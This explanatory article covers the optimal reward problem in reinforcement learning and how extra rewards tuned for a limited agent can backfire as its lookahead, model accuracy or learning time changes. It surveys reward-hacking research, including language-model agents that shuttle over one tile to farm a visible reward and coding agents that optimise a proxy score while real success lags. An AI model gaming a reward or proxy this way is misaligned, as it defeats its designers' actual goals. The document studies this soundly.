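# Internal rewards tuned for one capability level that fail at another

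## Why an agent's reward may differ from its designer's goal

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number it receives after each action. Most researchers in the field assume that this number expresses what the designer wants, for instance a point for winning a game and nothing otherwise. A smaller line of research starts from the observation that designers often get better results if they also reward something else, such as visits to unfamiliar places. Natural selection seems to have worked in a similar way: animals like sweet food and new surroundings, although selection acts only on how many descendants they leave. A reward of this sort suits an agent with particular limits, and there has been less research on what happens when those limits lift but the reward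 stays the same.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in a state $s$ (say, its square on a grid and whether it is hungry) and takes an action $a$. It then lands in a new state with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$, and receives a reward $r$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones: a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward that lies $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away is worth a little over a third of the same reward now. The value of a policy under a reward function $R$ is the discounted sum that it can expect to earn:

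$$V_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, proposed that every goal amounts to maximising a sum of this kind. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when this is true. Preferences must satisfy the four standard axioms of rational choice and a fifth about how delay affects value. The paper also covers the case in which the preferences belong to a designer and a separate agent does the maximising. In that case, a designer whose goals can be expressed as a reward function need not give the agent that same function.

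### One reward for judging, another for acting

In ordinary practice a single reward function does two jobs. It is the standard by which the designer judges the agent, and it is the signal that drives the agent's behaviour. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, regard this as a confusion of two things and separate them. The designer's objective, $R_O$, does the judging. The agent's reward, $R$, does the driving, and the designer is free to choose it. (The mismatch is therefore deliberate, unlike inner misalignment, where a trained system pursues a goal that its training did not select for.)

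*The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) gives chess as an example. The designer wants the program to win, but a win or loss comes only once per game, which gives the program very little to learn from. An extra reward for taking the opponent's queen gives more frequent feedback, even though the designer does not value capturing queens for its own sake.

A search can find a useful extra reward without relying on the designer's intuition. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) found one by exhaustive search. Their simulated animal lived on a 6 by 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for each time step on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness directly, but the animal could not eat while thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst,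 over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Every function that beat the best purely food-based reward also penalised thirst. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04 and was lower on either side. Some functions kept the animal free of thirst far more of the time but led to low fitness because they made drinking too attractive. An extra reward can therefore interfere with the objective even when the agent's abilities never change.

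Q-learning, the learning rule in that experiment, converges on the best policy given enough time, so in principle it could have learned the use of water from food rewards alone. The penalty for thirst makes it learn this faster. In a 2010 follow-up, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues simulated an animal that had to open boxes to get food. In one condition, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of its life. The best of some 54,000 reward functions still gave the hungry animal more reward when a box was just opening than in other hungry states. The animal spent that half learning to find and open boxes, so it already knew how when food appeared.

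### The optimal reward problem

These examples have a common form. Write $c$ for the agent's capability, meaning how well it can pursue any reward, and $J(R, c)$ for the designer's expected return from an agent of capability $c$ that pursues $R$. The optimal reward problem is to find

$$R^*(c) = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} J(R, c)$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions under consideration. Singh and colleagues first stated the problem in words, and the 2010 paper turned it into an equation. They hold the agent fixed, and so their version has no $c$; they also average over a range of environments and call the designer's return fitness. In both versions the quantity to maximise is the designer's return. The total that the agent collects by its own reward does not enter into it.

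If the candidate rewards include the objective itself, the optimal reward does at least as well as the objective, $J(R^*(c), c) \ge J(R_O, c)$, because the maximum over a set cannot be lower than the value of any member. As Sorg points out, this guarantee requires almost no assumptions about the agent. However, the guarantee applies only to the true optimum, and in practice designers search by simulation and settle for an approximation.

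It also holds at only one level of capability. If the agent improves from $c$ to $c'$ and keeps its old reward, we have to compare $J(R^*(c), c')$ with $J(R_O, c')$, the return from using the designer's objective in the improved agent.

Sorg and colleagues conjectured that an agent without any limits needs no separate reward, because an unlimited agent given the objective already achieves the highest objective return the environment permits. Their wording is slightly off, because it equates the best limited agent with the best unlimited one, while their reasoning concerns two unlimited agents, one given the objective and the other given a reward of the designer's choice. The thesis a year later compares those two unlimited agents and states outright that they achieve equal objective return. It is hard to see how this could be false under the definitions given, because the unlimited set contains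 every possible way of acting, including the best one.

But this result covers only unlimited agents that pursue the objective. An unlimited agent that pursues $R^*(c)$ will maximise $R^*(c)$, whatever objective return that brings the designer. So $R^*(c)$ is at least as good as the objective for an agent at level $c$, and at best equally good for an unlimited agent. Neither result determines how the two rewards compare at the levels in between. $R^*(c)$ may keep its advantage through many improvements in capability, lose it at the first, or lose it and later regain it. Sorg and colleagues did not settle this in their foraging experiments either, since they tuned a new reward for each planning depth and did not test it at the others.

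### When more capability does harm

Suppose that the agent's reward is the objective plus a bonus, $R = R_O + B$. A more capable agent can find more policies. Let $\pi$ be the policy that it followed before, and let $\pi'$ be the best of the newly reachable ones by the agent's own reward. The agent switches if $\pi'$ has the higher total, and the designer loses if $\pi'$ has the lower objective return. Both are true when

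$$V_B(\pi') - V_B(\pi) > V_{R_O}(\pi) - V_{R_O}(\pi') > 0$$

An increase in capability harms the designer when a newly available policy gains more bonus than it loses in objective return. If the old policy earns 10 in objective return and 2 in bonus, and the new one earns 6 and 8, switching raises the agent's total from 12 to 14 but lowers the designer's return by 4. The same bonus did no harm before the improvement because the agent could not carry out the new policy.

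This is a loss compared with the weaker agent. To decide whether to keep the bonus, a designer needs to compare the agent with an equally strong one that has no bonus. An improved agent may do better than it did before and still do worse than it would without the bonus.

The inequality also doesn't explain why a bonus would ever help. If an agent always chose correctly from a fixed set of policies, the objective itself would be the best reward at every level of capability. Bonuses help because limited agents misjudge the policies available to them or never find the good ones. As these failures disappear, the bonus stops helping and its harm shows up.

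Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) give a more general definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the functions rank some pair of policies in the set in opposite order. In one of their examples, the owner of a cleaning robot values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 3, but the robot earns 1 for any room. Cleaning the attic and bedroom therefore earns the robot more than cleaning only the kitchen, although the owner values it less. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Over any finite set of policies, some less trivial pair of reward functions is also unhackable, subject to a technical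 condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later added. The result for all policies is a fairly weak reason to expect trouble as the set of reachable policies grows, because it shows only that a badly ranked pair exists, not that any agent will move from the better policy to the worse.

Experiments suggest that more capable agents sometimes do worse by their designer's standard. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) define an agent's optimisation power as the range of policies it can effectively search, which is close to the idea of capability used here. They wrote nine deliberately flawed rewards for four simulated tasks and trained agents of different sizes on them. In five of the nine cases the true reward fell as the agents grew stronger, and in four of those five it fell abruptly. One flawed reward favoured high average speed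 on a highway, where the real aim was short journeys. Small networks let a car merge from the ramp, but larger ones kept it there indefinitely so that the highway traffic never had to slow down. In the Atari game Riverraid, by contrast, larger networks rewarded for surviving without shooting also scored better on the true reward. None of these rewards had been tuned to suit a weak agent, so the study is evidence about when a flawed reward becomes harmful, but it doesn't test whether a reward tuned for weak agents fails in stronger ones.

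In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that knows its environment fully and maximises a fixed, imperfect reward over outcomes. They prove that such an agent does worse than a policy chosen in complete ignorance, unless the designer has supplied a vast amount of information about what is desirable. The proof assumes that the value of one outcome, or of one cluster of similar outcomes, gives the agent no information about the value of another. Real preferences are surely more regular than that, and Marklund and colleagues concede that even the cluster version of this assumption is unlikely to hold exactly.

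Their second, more encouraging result concerns an agent weakened by having to trade expected reward against distance from an ignorant baseline policy. However little information the reward contains, some choice of reward and optimisation strength lets this agent beat the baseline, provided that the candidate baseline policies sometimes differ in how well they really do. They call this "Goldilocks' Law".

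### Four kinds of capability

An agent can improve in several ways, which the single number $c$ used so far does not distinguish. A bonus that still helps the agent after one kind of improvement may not help after another.

Lookahead is the number of future steps a planning agent considers before it acts. An agent with a lookahead of three adds up the rewards it expects over the next three steps and counts later rewards as zero. If its objective rewards only food and the nearest food is six steps away, the agent has no reason to prefer one direction to another.

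Learning time is how much experience the agent gets before its opportunity to earn ends. Sorg treats slow learning as a limit like any other, reasoning that an ideal learner exists and that designers would use it if it didn't require so much computation.

Model accuracy is how well the agent predicts the effects of its actions. Its effect on performance depends on lookahead. A learned model of the world may reverse the true ranking of two policies, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that this is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies. It also derives a planning horizon within which a small tolerance for error is enough to keep the agent safe. An agent that plans further ahead with a poor model can therefore do worse even when its reward is perfect, so if performance falls after lookahead increases, that is not by itself evidence against the bonus.

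An agent's power is what it can reach or change. Marklund and colleagues measure something similar for each outcome, namely the highest probability with which any policy could bring it about if chosen with full knowledge of the environment. Finer motor control or access to more of the world can increase an agent's power without changing its planning or learning.

Published measures match these four quantities only loosely. Pan and colleagues varied training time, which is learning time, the precision of actions, which is a form of power, and the quality of observations, which comes nearest to model accuracy. Their main measure, however, was the number of parameters in the network, which is none of the four. Adding parameters can leave the relevant ability unchanged. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on small grid worlds.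 In one, the visible reward was given for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and the hidden objective was to complete laps. The models learned to step back and forth over a single tile. At both 7 and 14 billion parameters, the visible reward settled at about 22 and the hidden one near 0, out of a possible 50 or so. The larger models explored no more widely than the small ones.

### Three rewards for curiosity

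Many of the bonuses in this literature are intrinsic rewards, which the agent computes from its own experience or internal state, regardless of whether it succeeds at the task. Three of them are easy to confuse.

A novelty reward pays for what the agent has seldom tried. Sorg and colleagues use a version that depends on $n(s,a)$, the number of times that the agent has already taken action $a$ in state $s$:

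$$r_{\text{novelty}} = \frac{1}{n(s,a) + 1}$$

The agent's reward is 1 for the first attempt, 1/2 for the second and 1/10 for the tenth. These rewards soon become negligible in a small world, but they may not in one where the agent keeps encountering new states.

A prediction-error reward pays for surprise. If the agent predicted the observation $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ and then saw $o_{t+1}$, a common form is the squared distance between the two:

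$$r_{\text{error}} = \lVert o_{t+1} - \hat{o}_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

Whether an agent should seek out errors in its model depends on whether it can learn from them. In one of their foraging worlds, Sorg and colleagues found that the best reward gave a negative weight to a measure of model error. Their agent could not model a certain dark room correctly, so it did better by avoiding the room.

Information gain pays for a change of mind. The agent holds a belief $b$, which assigns a probability to each environment $M$ that it might be in. After an observation it revises $b$ to $b'$ by Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of the environments that made the observation likely. The reward is the distance between the new belief and the old (the Kullback–Leibler divergence):

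$$r_{\text{info}} = \sum_M b'(M) \log \frac{b'(M)}{b(M)}$$

Rewards for prediction error and information gain can diverge widely, as when an agent watches repeated tosses of a coin it is already certain is fair. Its best prediction, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, is one half, so every toss gives it a prediction-error reward of 0.25 and an information-gain reward of zero, for as long as the tossing goes on.

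## Limited lookahead: a bonus that helps a short-sighted planner

The effect of lookahead can be worked out by hand in a corridor of seven cells, numbered 0 to 6. The agent starts in cell 0 and moves one cell left or right at each step; moving left from cell 0 leaves it in place. Reaching cell 6 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.99. The agent has a perfect model of the corridor. At every step it compares all the plans that fit within its lookahead, makes the first move of the best one, and then plans again. If several moves tie, it picks one at random.

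With a lookahead of 3, the agent sees no reward from cells 0, 1 or 2, so it wanders until it reaches cell 3, where the goal is within its lookahead. It takes 15 moves on average, while the shortest path takes six. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.3 for every entry into cell 3. The agent sees the bonus from the start and walks straight to it. From cell 3, reaching the goal in three moves is worth 0.99², or about 0.98, while stepping out of the cell and back in is worth about 0.30, so the agent continues to the goal and arrives in six moves in total.

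With a lookahead of 4, the same bonus keeps the agent from ever reaching the goal. From cell 4, which is two moves from the goal, going straight there is worth 0.99. But four steps are just enough to go back to cell 3, collect the bonus and still reach the goal, which is worth 0.3 + 0.97, or 1.27, so the agent turns back. It then heads for the goal again, reaches cell 4 and makes the same choice.

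The average number of moves from cell 0 to the goal is as follows:

| Lookahead | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 42 |
| 1 | 31 | never arrives |
| 2 | 22 | 9 |
| 3 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | never arrives |
| 5 | 7 | never arrives |
| 6 or more | 6 | never arrives |

The bonus helps at only two lookahead depths. (At a lookahead of 1 the agent also turns back in cell 4, but in this case because it cannot see the goal from there.) An agent with a lookahead of 6 and no bonus does as well as one with a lookahead of 3 and the bonus.

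The agent with a lookahead of 4 never plans to stay in the corridor. In cell 4, it always plans to make one detour and then go to the goal, but it constantly replans and drops each plan halfway. An agent with unlimited lookahead would circle on purpose, even without replanning, because entering cell 3 on every other move forever is worth about 15.

Turning back in cell 4 delays the goal by two steps, which reduces the value of reaching it by a little under 0.02. A bonus smaller than that never makes the delay worthwhile for an agent that can see the goal from cell 4. Yet it guides the agent with a lookahead of 3 just as well as a bonus of 0.3, because it only has to break ties. For that agent, bonuses of 0.01 and 0.3 are equally good solutions to the optimal reward problem, so a designer who tests only at that depth has no reason to choose 0.01, the one that still works when the lookahead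 increases. Giving the bonus only on the first visit would also work at every lookahead from 3 upwards.

### The worm world

The short-sighted agent's difficulty is general. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), which concerns language-model agents, proves that for any lookahead of $k$ steps there is a world in which the agent gets no reward. In that world, the agent repeatedly chooses between a good path and a decoy, and the good path gives a reward only at step $k+1$. The two paths look the same within $k$ steps, so an agent that breaks ties in favour of the decoy misses every reward.

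Sorg and colleagues measured how much a bonus makes up for limited lookahead. Their first experiment takes place on a 3 by 3 grid in which walls turn each row into a dead-end corridor. When a simulated bird eats the worm at the right-hand end of one row, a new worm immediately appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer's objective is the number of worms eaten per step. The bird always sees where the worm is, learns the effects of its actions by counting outcomes, and plans with a fixed lookahead. From the worst position, it needs a lookahead of 8 for its plan to reach the next worm.

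A bird with a shorter view often has no worm in sight and would move at random. To make its search more systematic, the researchers added a reward for recency. If $c(s,a)$ is the number of steps since the bird last took action $a$ in state $s$, the bonus is

$$r_{\text{recency}} = 1 - \frac{1}{c(s,a)}$$

The recency bonus is 0 for an action the bird has just taken in the same state, 0.5 for one it last took there two steps ago, and 0.9 for one it last took there ten steps ago. The bird's full reward is $\beta_E$ for eating plus $\beta_c$ times the recency bonus, so a bird with no worm in view heads for whatever it has neglected longest.

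For each lookahead from 0 to 9, Sorg and colleagues searched for the pair of weights that led to the most worms eaten over 10,000 steps, then tested that pair in 200 trials of 200,000 steps each. At a lookahead of 0, the bonus makes no difference because the bird does not plan. It also makes no difference at 8 and above, where the bird is in effect unlimited and the plain objective already gives the best possible result, as they conjectured for unlimited agents. At the depths in between, the bonus helps a great deal. At some of them, a bird with the bonus eats at least as many worms as a bird without it that looks two steps further.

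So the need for the bonus disappears as lookahead grows. The experiment doesn't show whether the bonus then does harm, because Sorg and colleagues tested the weights tuned for each depth only at that depth. One could find out by giving the best reward for a lookahead of 3 to a bird with a lookahead of 8 and counting the worms it eats. The corridor example is a reason to expect a loss if the recency weight is large, but it may be a poor guide to the size of the loss. In the worm world the bird has to keep crossing the grid to eat, so exploring and eating conflict less.

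More recent evidence from *SpecBench* (2026) is related to this question but does not answer it. Coding agents optimised a fixed proxy score, and the gap between their success on the proxy and on the real task grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. But a larger step budget lets an agent search more, not look further ahead, and nobody had tuned the proxy for a small budget.

### Retuning the reward and what it costs

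A designer could keep a bonus from becoming outdated by adjusting it for as long as the agent runs. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, describes a method that treats the weights in the reward as settings that control behaviour. It uses the agent's experience to estimate how a small change in each weight would affect the designer's return, then moves the weights in the direction that raises that return.

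The method was tested in a version of the worm world where one move in ten goes astray. The paper counts depth slightly differently, so a lookahead of 6 is enough there to see any worm. All the agents began with the plain objective as their reward. At every depth below 6, agents that adjusted their reward finished with much better results than those that did not. At 6, adjustment brought no gain. With rewards based on recency, agents with a lookahead of 3 or more reached the best possible return, and shallower ones got lower returns. No agent's lookahead increased during a run, so it is unclear how fast the method would remove a bonus that was no longer useful. The method also requires the designer's own reward to be available throughout the agent's life.

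Tuning the bonus takes computing time that the agent could spend looking further ahead. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) counted this time in *Strong Mitigation*, where they used a slightly larger grid to compare planners that looked 3 to 11 steps ahead, with and without a reward learned along the way. When an agent had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision, the best choice was a shallow planner that spent part of its time learning a better reward. With more time, a deeper planner with the plain objective did better, and at a lookahead of 11 it played perfectly. A designer who expects to have more and more computing time would therefore do well to drop the bonus at some point, even if it never did any harm.

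In the board game Othello, looking ahead to near the end of the game takes too much computation. Learning a reward nearly doubled the time per decision at the largest setting tested, but the planner still did better with reward learning than without it when given the same amount of time.

A low discount factor also makes an agent short-sighted. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) introduced a method for learning a substitute reward for such agents. On one control task, the substitute raised the average score from about 3,200 to 3,400 even at a discount factor of 0.99, the highest at which the underlying learning method still worked. The substitute was harder to learn for agents with shorter horizons, which needed it most.

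### A far-sighted bird that cannot see the worm

Looking further ahead doesn't help an agent that lacks the information it needs to plan. In their second experiment, Sorg and colleagues gave the bird practically unlimited lookahead but let it see the worm only when it stood on the same square. The bird is limited here by its model of the world, because it plans as if its current observation contained everything that matters, and that observation does not include where it has already searched.

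With the plain objective, the bird tends to stay at the corridor end it has just checked and try again. It has sometimes found worms at the ends of corridors, so its model assigns every end some chance of holding one, including that one. Over 200,000 steps it eats fewer than two worms on average, while a bird that moves at random eats about 1,200. With the best recency bonus it eats about 14,900. An ideal planner that keeps track of where it has looked eats about 23,000.

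Sorg and colleagues found the same pattern in the gradient experiments. When the worm was hidden and the reward stayed fixed at the objective, agents that planned did worse than one that did not.

The best weights in the hidden-worm experiment were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for recency. Sorg explains that the recency weight has to be large to outweigh the model's false prediction that food is close by. These weights look risky if the bird's sight improves. Eating a worm would add 0.147 to its reward, while any action it last took ten steps earlier would add 0.89, so a bird that could suddenly see the worm would gain little by going straight to it. Nobody has tested this either, but here the agent's weights suggest a conflict.

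### Avoiding what the agent models badly

In the third and fourth experiments, the bird's model is accurate in most places but wrong in one. In the dark-room world, the worm alternates between the two right-hand corners, and the short route between them passes through a dark room two squares long. The bird's location sensor gives the same reading in both squares. With the plain objective, the bird keeps entering the room and coming out on the same side, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other side.

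The fourth experiment replaces the room with a fan, which blows the bird away from the worm whenever it stands on a particular square. The bird's model cannot represent this because it treats the bird's next position as independent of the worm's location, so the bird tries to push through.

In both worlds, the reward could combine eating, a fading novelty bonus, and a measure of the model's recent errors. The best combination always put a strong negative weight on the errors, close to −1, and made the bird take the long way round. The table shows worms eaten per step, with the hidden-worm experiment for comparison. The last row shows the ideal planner for the hidden-worm experiment and the best agent that avoids the troublesome squares for the other two worlds.

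| Agent | Hidden worm | Dark room | Fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.0060 | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Plain objective | 0.0000086 | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best reward found | 0.0745 | 0.0895 | 0.0806 |
| Reference agent | 0.1153 | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

Sorg and colleagues then swapped the two rewards. The one tuned for the dark room scored 0.0782 in the fan world, and the one tuned for the fan scored 0.0896 in the dark room, so little or nothing was lost. Apart from a trial of rounded weights, these swaps are the paper's only tests of a reward outside the conditions that produced it. The swaps changed the world but not the agent. The results fit the idea that a good bonus is matched to the agent's weakness more than to its surroundings, but they don't show how a bonus performs once the agent no longer has that weakness.

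For the error penalty, the formula itself gives a partial answer. Each time the bird acts, it computes an error $\delta$ for every outcome that its model considered. If the model gave an outcome probability $p$, the error is $1-p$ when the outcome occurs and $-p$ when it does not. The bird keeps a running average of these errors,

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + 0.1\,(\delta - \mu)$$

and the penalty is proportional to $\mu^2$, averaged over the parts of the model. Suppose that a move succeeds nine times in ten and that the model has this right. The error is then +0.1 nine times in ten and −0.9 the tenth time, which averages to zero. The running average stays near zero, and its square comes to about 0.005. In a world without randomness the penalty vanishes entirely. In the dark room, by contrast, the errors come in runs. A bird that keeps entering at the top keeps coming out at the top, while its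 model goes on giving both exits a chance, so $\mu$ drifts away from zero.

The prediction-error reward squares each error separately, so a fair coin keeps giving a reward of 0.25 per toss. Here the bird averages the errors before squaring, so the same coin gives about 0.013.

The penalty therefore shrinks towards zero as the model becomes correct. If the designer gave the bird a sensor that could tell the two dark squares apart, the penalty for taking the shortcut would in time almost disappear. But the running averages change only when the bird enters the room, and the penalty discourages it from entering. A bird that has the better sensor from the start should have no trouble, but one that receives it late might keep avoiding the room for a long time.

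The recency bonus does not fade, because it depends on elapsed time rather than on what the bird knows. A bird that has walked the same circuit of 100 different actions a thousand times still earns 0.99 for each action. This helps in the worm world, where the worms keep moving and a novelty bonus such as $1/(n+1)$ would shrink while the short-sighted bird still needed guidance. However, the recency bonus also stays at full size when the bird no longer needs it.

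### Scoring the end of the plan instead

Game-playing programs usually deal with a short view in another way, which Claude Shannon described for chess in 1950. The program looks a fixed number of moves ahead and attaches a score to each position at which it stops, as an estimate of what would follow. These final positions are the leaves of the planning tree. With a lookahead of $H$ steps and a score $L(s)$ for each state, the planner maximises

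$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t R_O(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + \gamma^H L(s_H)$$

In *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (2011), Sorg, Singh and Lewis asked whether a designer could do better by modifying the reward than by scoring leaf states. The designer cannot if short lookahead is the planner's only limitation. Suppose the leaf score $L(s)$ is the true value of state $s$, meaning the most that any policy could earn from there. The score then accounts for exactly the rewards beyond the planner's lookahead, so even a lookahead of 1 is enough for perfect play.

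In the corridor, the true value of each cell $k$ before the goal is $0.99^{5-k}$, which rises from 0.95 in cell 0 to 1 in cell 5. A planner that uses these values as scores reaches the goal in six moves at any lookahead of 1 or more. Unlike the bonus in cell 3, the scores do not have to match the agent's lookahead. However, the designer has to know the true values to set them, and a designer who knew those would have little need for a planner.

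Sorg and colleagues also proved that leaf scores are equivalent to one kind of extra reward, potential-based shaping. Two plans that begin and end in the same states but take different routes receive the same leaf score, but other kinds of extra reward can favour one route over the other. This matters because practical planners try out only a sample of possible futures, so they make mistakes inside the tree as well as at its edge.

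To test this, the researchers used random mazes of 25 squares, eight of which were pits that sent the agent back to the start. One planner drew only two samples for each action. With a learned reward, it played almost perfectly at every depth tested. With the true values as leaf scores, it did better looking one step ahead than three. A second planner, which traced 100 possible paths before each move, did better with leaf scores when it looked 5 steps ahead than when it looked 15.

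This is a rare case in which the aid stays fixed while lookahead grows, and the agent does get worse. The drop came from sampling error, which increased with each extra layer of the tree between the planner and the aid's scores. The scores themselves were exactly right. A planner that took more samples as it looked further might not have got worse.

Sorg repeated the comparison in Othello, again with 100 paths per move. Learned rewards were no better than leaf scores when the program looked 2 moves ahead, but clearly better at 16. At 32, the best learned reward and the best leaf score did equally well, perhaps because 100 paths of that length are too few to give reliable estimates, whatever reward or score is added. As in the worm world, he learned a separate reward for each depth.

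### When a shorter view is better

Planning further ahead can hurt even an agent that has no bonus. Two recent studies of learned world models measured this effect. *HaM-World* (2026) varied only the planning horizon of trained agents on four control tasks. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, the return on three of the tasks was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the standard setting of 6. *Certified World Models* (2026) estimated that a learned model of a two-jointed swinging arm could be trusted for up to 82 steps. The best planning depth was 41 steps, and the agent never succeeded at depths of 164 or more.

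The obvious remedy is to leave the reward unchanged and shorten the agent's planning horizon. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) worked out when this helps agents that see only part of their situation. They control the horizon through the discount factor $\gamma$. The effective horizon is about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is 50 steps at $\gamma = 0.98$ and about 4 at $\gamma = 0.73$. A shorter horizon makes the agent neglect later rewards, but it also reduces the number of steps over which errors in the agent's model can affect its plans. Each problem has a discount factor above which the best policy no longer changes, so raising the discount factor further only increases the effect of those errors.

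Lefebvre and Durand generated 10,000 random problems with ten states each, then merged states so that the agent could distinguish only eight, six, four, two or one. The fewer states it could distinguish, the lower this threshold tended to be. When it could not tell any states apart, an agent that considered only the next reward did as well as possible. They also trained agents to balance a pole on a cart. The longest horizon was best with perfect sensors, a shorter one could do better with slightly noisy sensors, and no horizon helped with very noisy sensors. The theory covers only worlds with finitely many states, and its bounds depend on the true model, which a designer rarely has.

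Planning with language models similarly involves choosing how far to commit before observing again. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared long plans based on guesses about what the model had not yet observed with short plans based only on what it had. Across three models, the two were about equally accurate. Short plans led to fewer failed attempts but needed more calls to the model.

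Shortening an agent's lookahead helps only if some reward remains within it. In Lefebvre and Durand's random problems every action gives some reward, and the pole-balancer earns a point at each step, so even a short-sighted agent has a reward to aim for. The bird that cannot see the worm has none, so cutting its lookahead to zero would return it to random movement and 0.0060 worms per step. The recency bonus gives it twelve times as many.

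## Limited learning time: eating bait or learning to fish

The bird in the worm world can plan because it has a model of the grid. Many agents have no model and learn from experience alone which action is best in each state, so their main limit is learning time. In this section, capability means learning time and, later, the choice of learning algorithm.

Sorg studied learning time in a 6 by 6 grid with barriers, an endless supply of worms in the top right corner and an endless supply of fish in the bottom right. The agent can move, pick up a worm or eat. It can eat worms on the spot, but it catches a fish only if it arrives with a worm as bait, and it can carry only one worm at a time. If it eats along the way, it loses the bait. A worm is worth 0.04 to the designer and a fish 1.0.

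The agent uses Q-learning. It keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ of how much reward will follow if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. All estimates start at zero. After a step from $s$ to $s'$, the agent updates one of them:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[R(s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate nine times in ten and a random one otherwise. Each update changes only the estimate for the step just taken, so the first fish raises the estimate for the last step of the route, the second fish raises the estimate for the step before that, and so on. Eating worms requires no such route, so the agent learns it much sooner.

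### Three kinds of best reward

Sorg varied the agent's lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. For each lifetime he searched a grid of some 59,000 reward functions, which assigned one number to having just eaten a worm, another to having just eaten a fish, and a third to having eaten neither. The best reward changed twice as the lifetime grew:

| Lifetime in steps | Reward for a worm | Reward for a fish | What the agent eats |
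|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 12,000 | slightly positive | none | worms |
| 12,000 to 25,000 | strongly positive | strongly negative | worms |
| 26,000 or more | strongly negative | strongly positive | fish |

The agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. If it has less time, the reward for fish hardly matters, because it won't catch any. With somewhat more time it could learn, but not soon enough to make up for the worms it missed while learning. The best reward in that case penalises fish, even though the designer values a fish 25 times as highly as a worm. From 26,000 steps, learning to fish is worthwhile, and a penalty on worms keeps the agent from settling for them.

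For comparison, Sorg also gave the agent the plain objective. To make it as favourable as he could, he added a constant to all three rewards and tuned it separately for each lifetime. The constant doesn't change which of two equally long lives is better, but it does affect exploration. A negative constant, for instance, soon makes actions the agent has tried look worse than those it hasn't. Even with the tuned constant, the plain objective did worse than the best reward at every lifetime. The difference was small up to 25,000 steps, then rose sharply, and levelled off at about 450 beyond 40,000. With the plain objective, the agent ate worms at lifetimes up to about 40,000 steps. It estimates that eating a worm on every step for ever is worth 0.04/(1 − 0.99), or 4, so it has good reason to keep eating worms until it has learned what fishing is worth.

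### What the bait reward costs in a longer life

Sorg also plotted the earnings over time of two agents, one with the reward that works best over 25,000 steps and one with the reward that works best over 26,000. The first soon finds the worms and keeps eating them. The second earns little for about 12,000 steps, then catches fish at a steady rate and overtakes the first by step 26,000. To catch up in those last 14,000 steps, it must earn nearly twice as much per step as the first. If both rates hold, it will have earned about 40% more by step 50,000.

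An agent with the bait reward keeps collecting worms when it lives longer, so it does no worse in absolute terms, but it misses the fish it could have caught. For lifetimes up to about 40,000 steps, an agent with the plain objective also eats worms, so replacing the bait reward with the plain objective should make little difference. Beyond that point, the agent with the plain objective fishes and does better. A reward tuned for one lifetime can therefore remain harmless over a fairly wide range of longer ones. The opposite mistake is also harmful, because an agent with the fishing reward that stops at 12,000 steps has achieved almost nothing.

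Sorg also found that the more often the agent explores by acting at random, the longer its lifetime must be before the best reward favours fish over worms. Each random action has a one in six chance of being "eat", which wastes the bait. On a ten-step walk, an agent that takes one random action in ten loses its worm about 15% of the time, compared with 58% for an agent that acts at random half the time. Two agents with the same lifetime may therefore need opposite rewards because one of them explores more.

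### Rewards tuned to one learning algorithm

Designers often choose a reward by trying several on the learner they have. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) examined what happens when the learner then changes. They call a reward overfitted to a learner if another reward does worse with that learner but better across a wider range of learners.

Booth and colleagues used a version of Singh and colleagues' grid with food and water. The score is again the number of steps without hunger, and the reward depends only on hunger and thirst. Each episode lasts 200 steps. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions, with ten agents per function, and ranked the functions by score. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the functions again.

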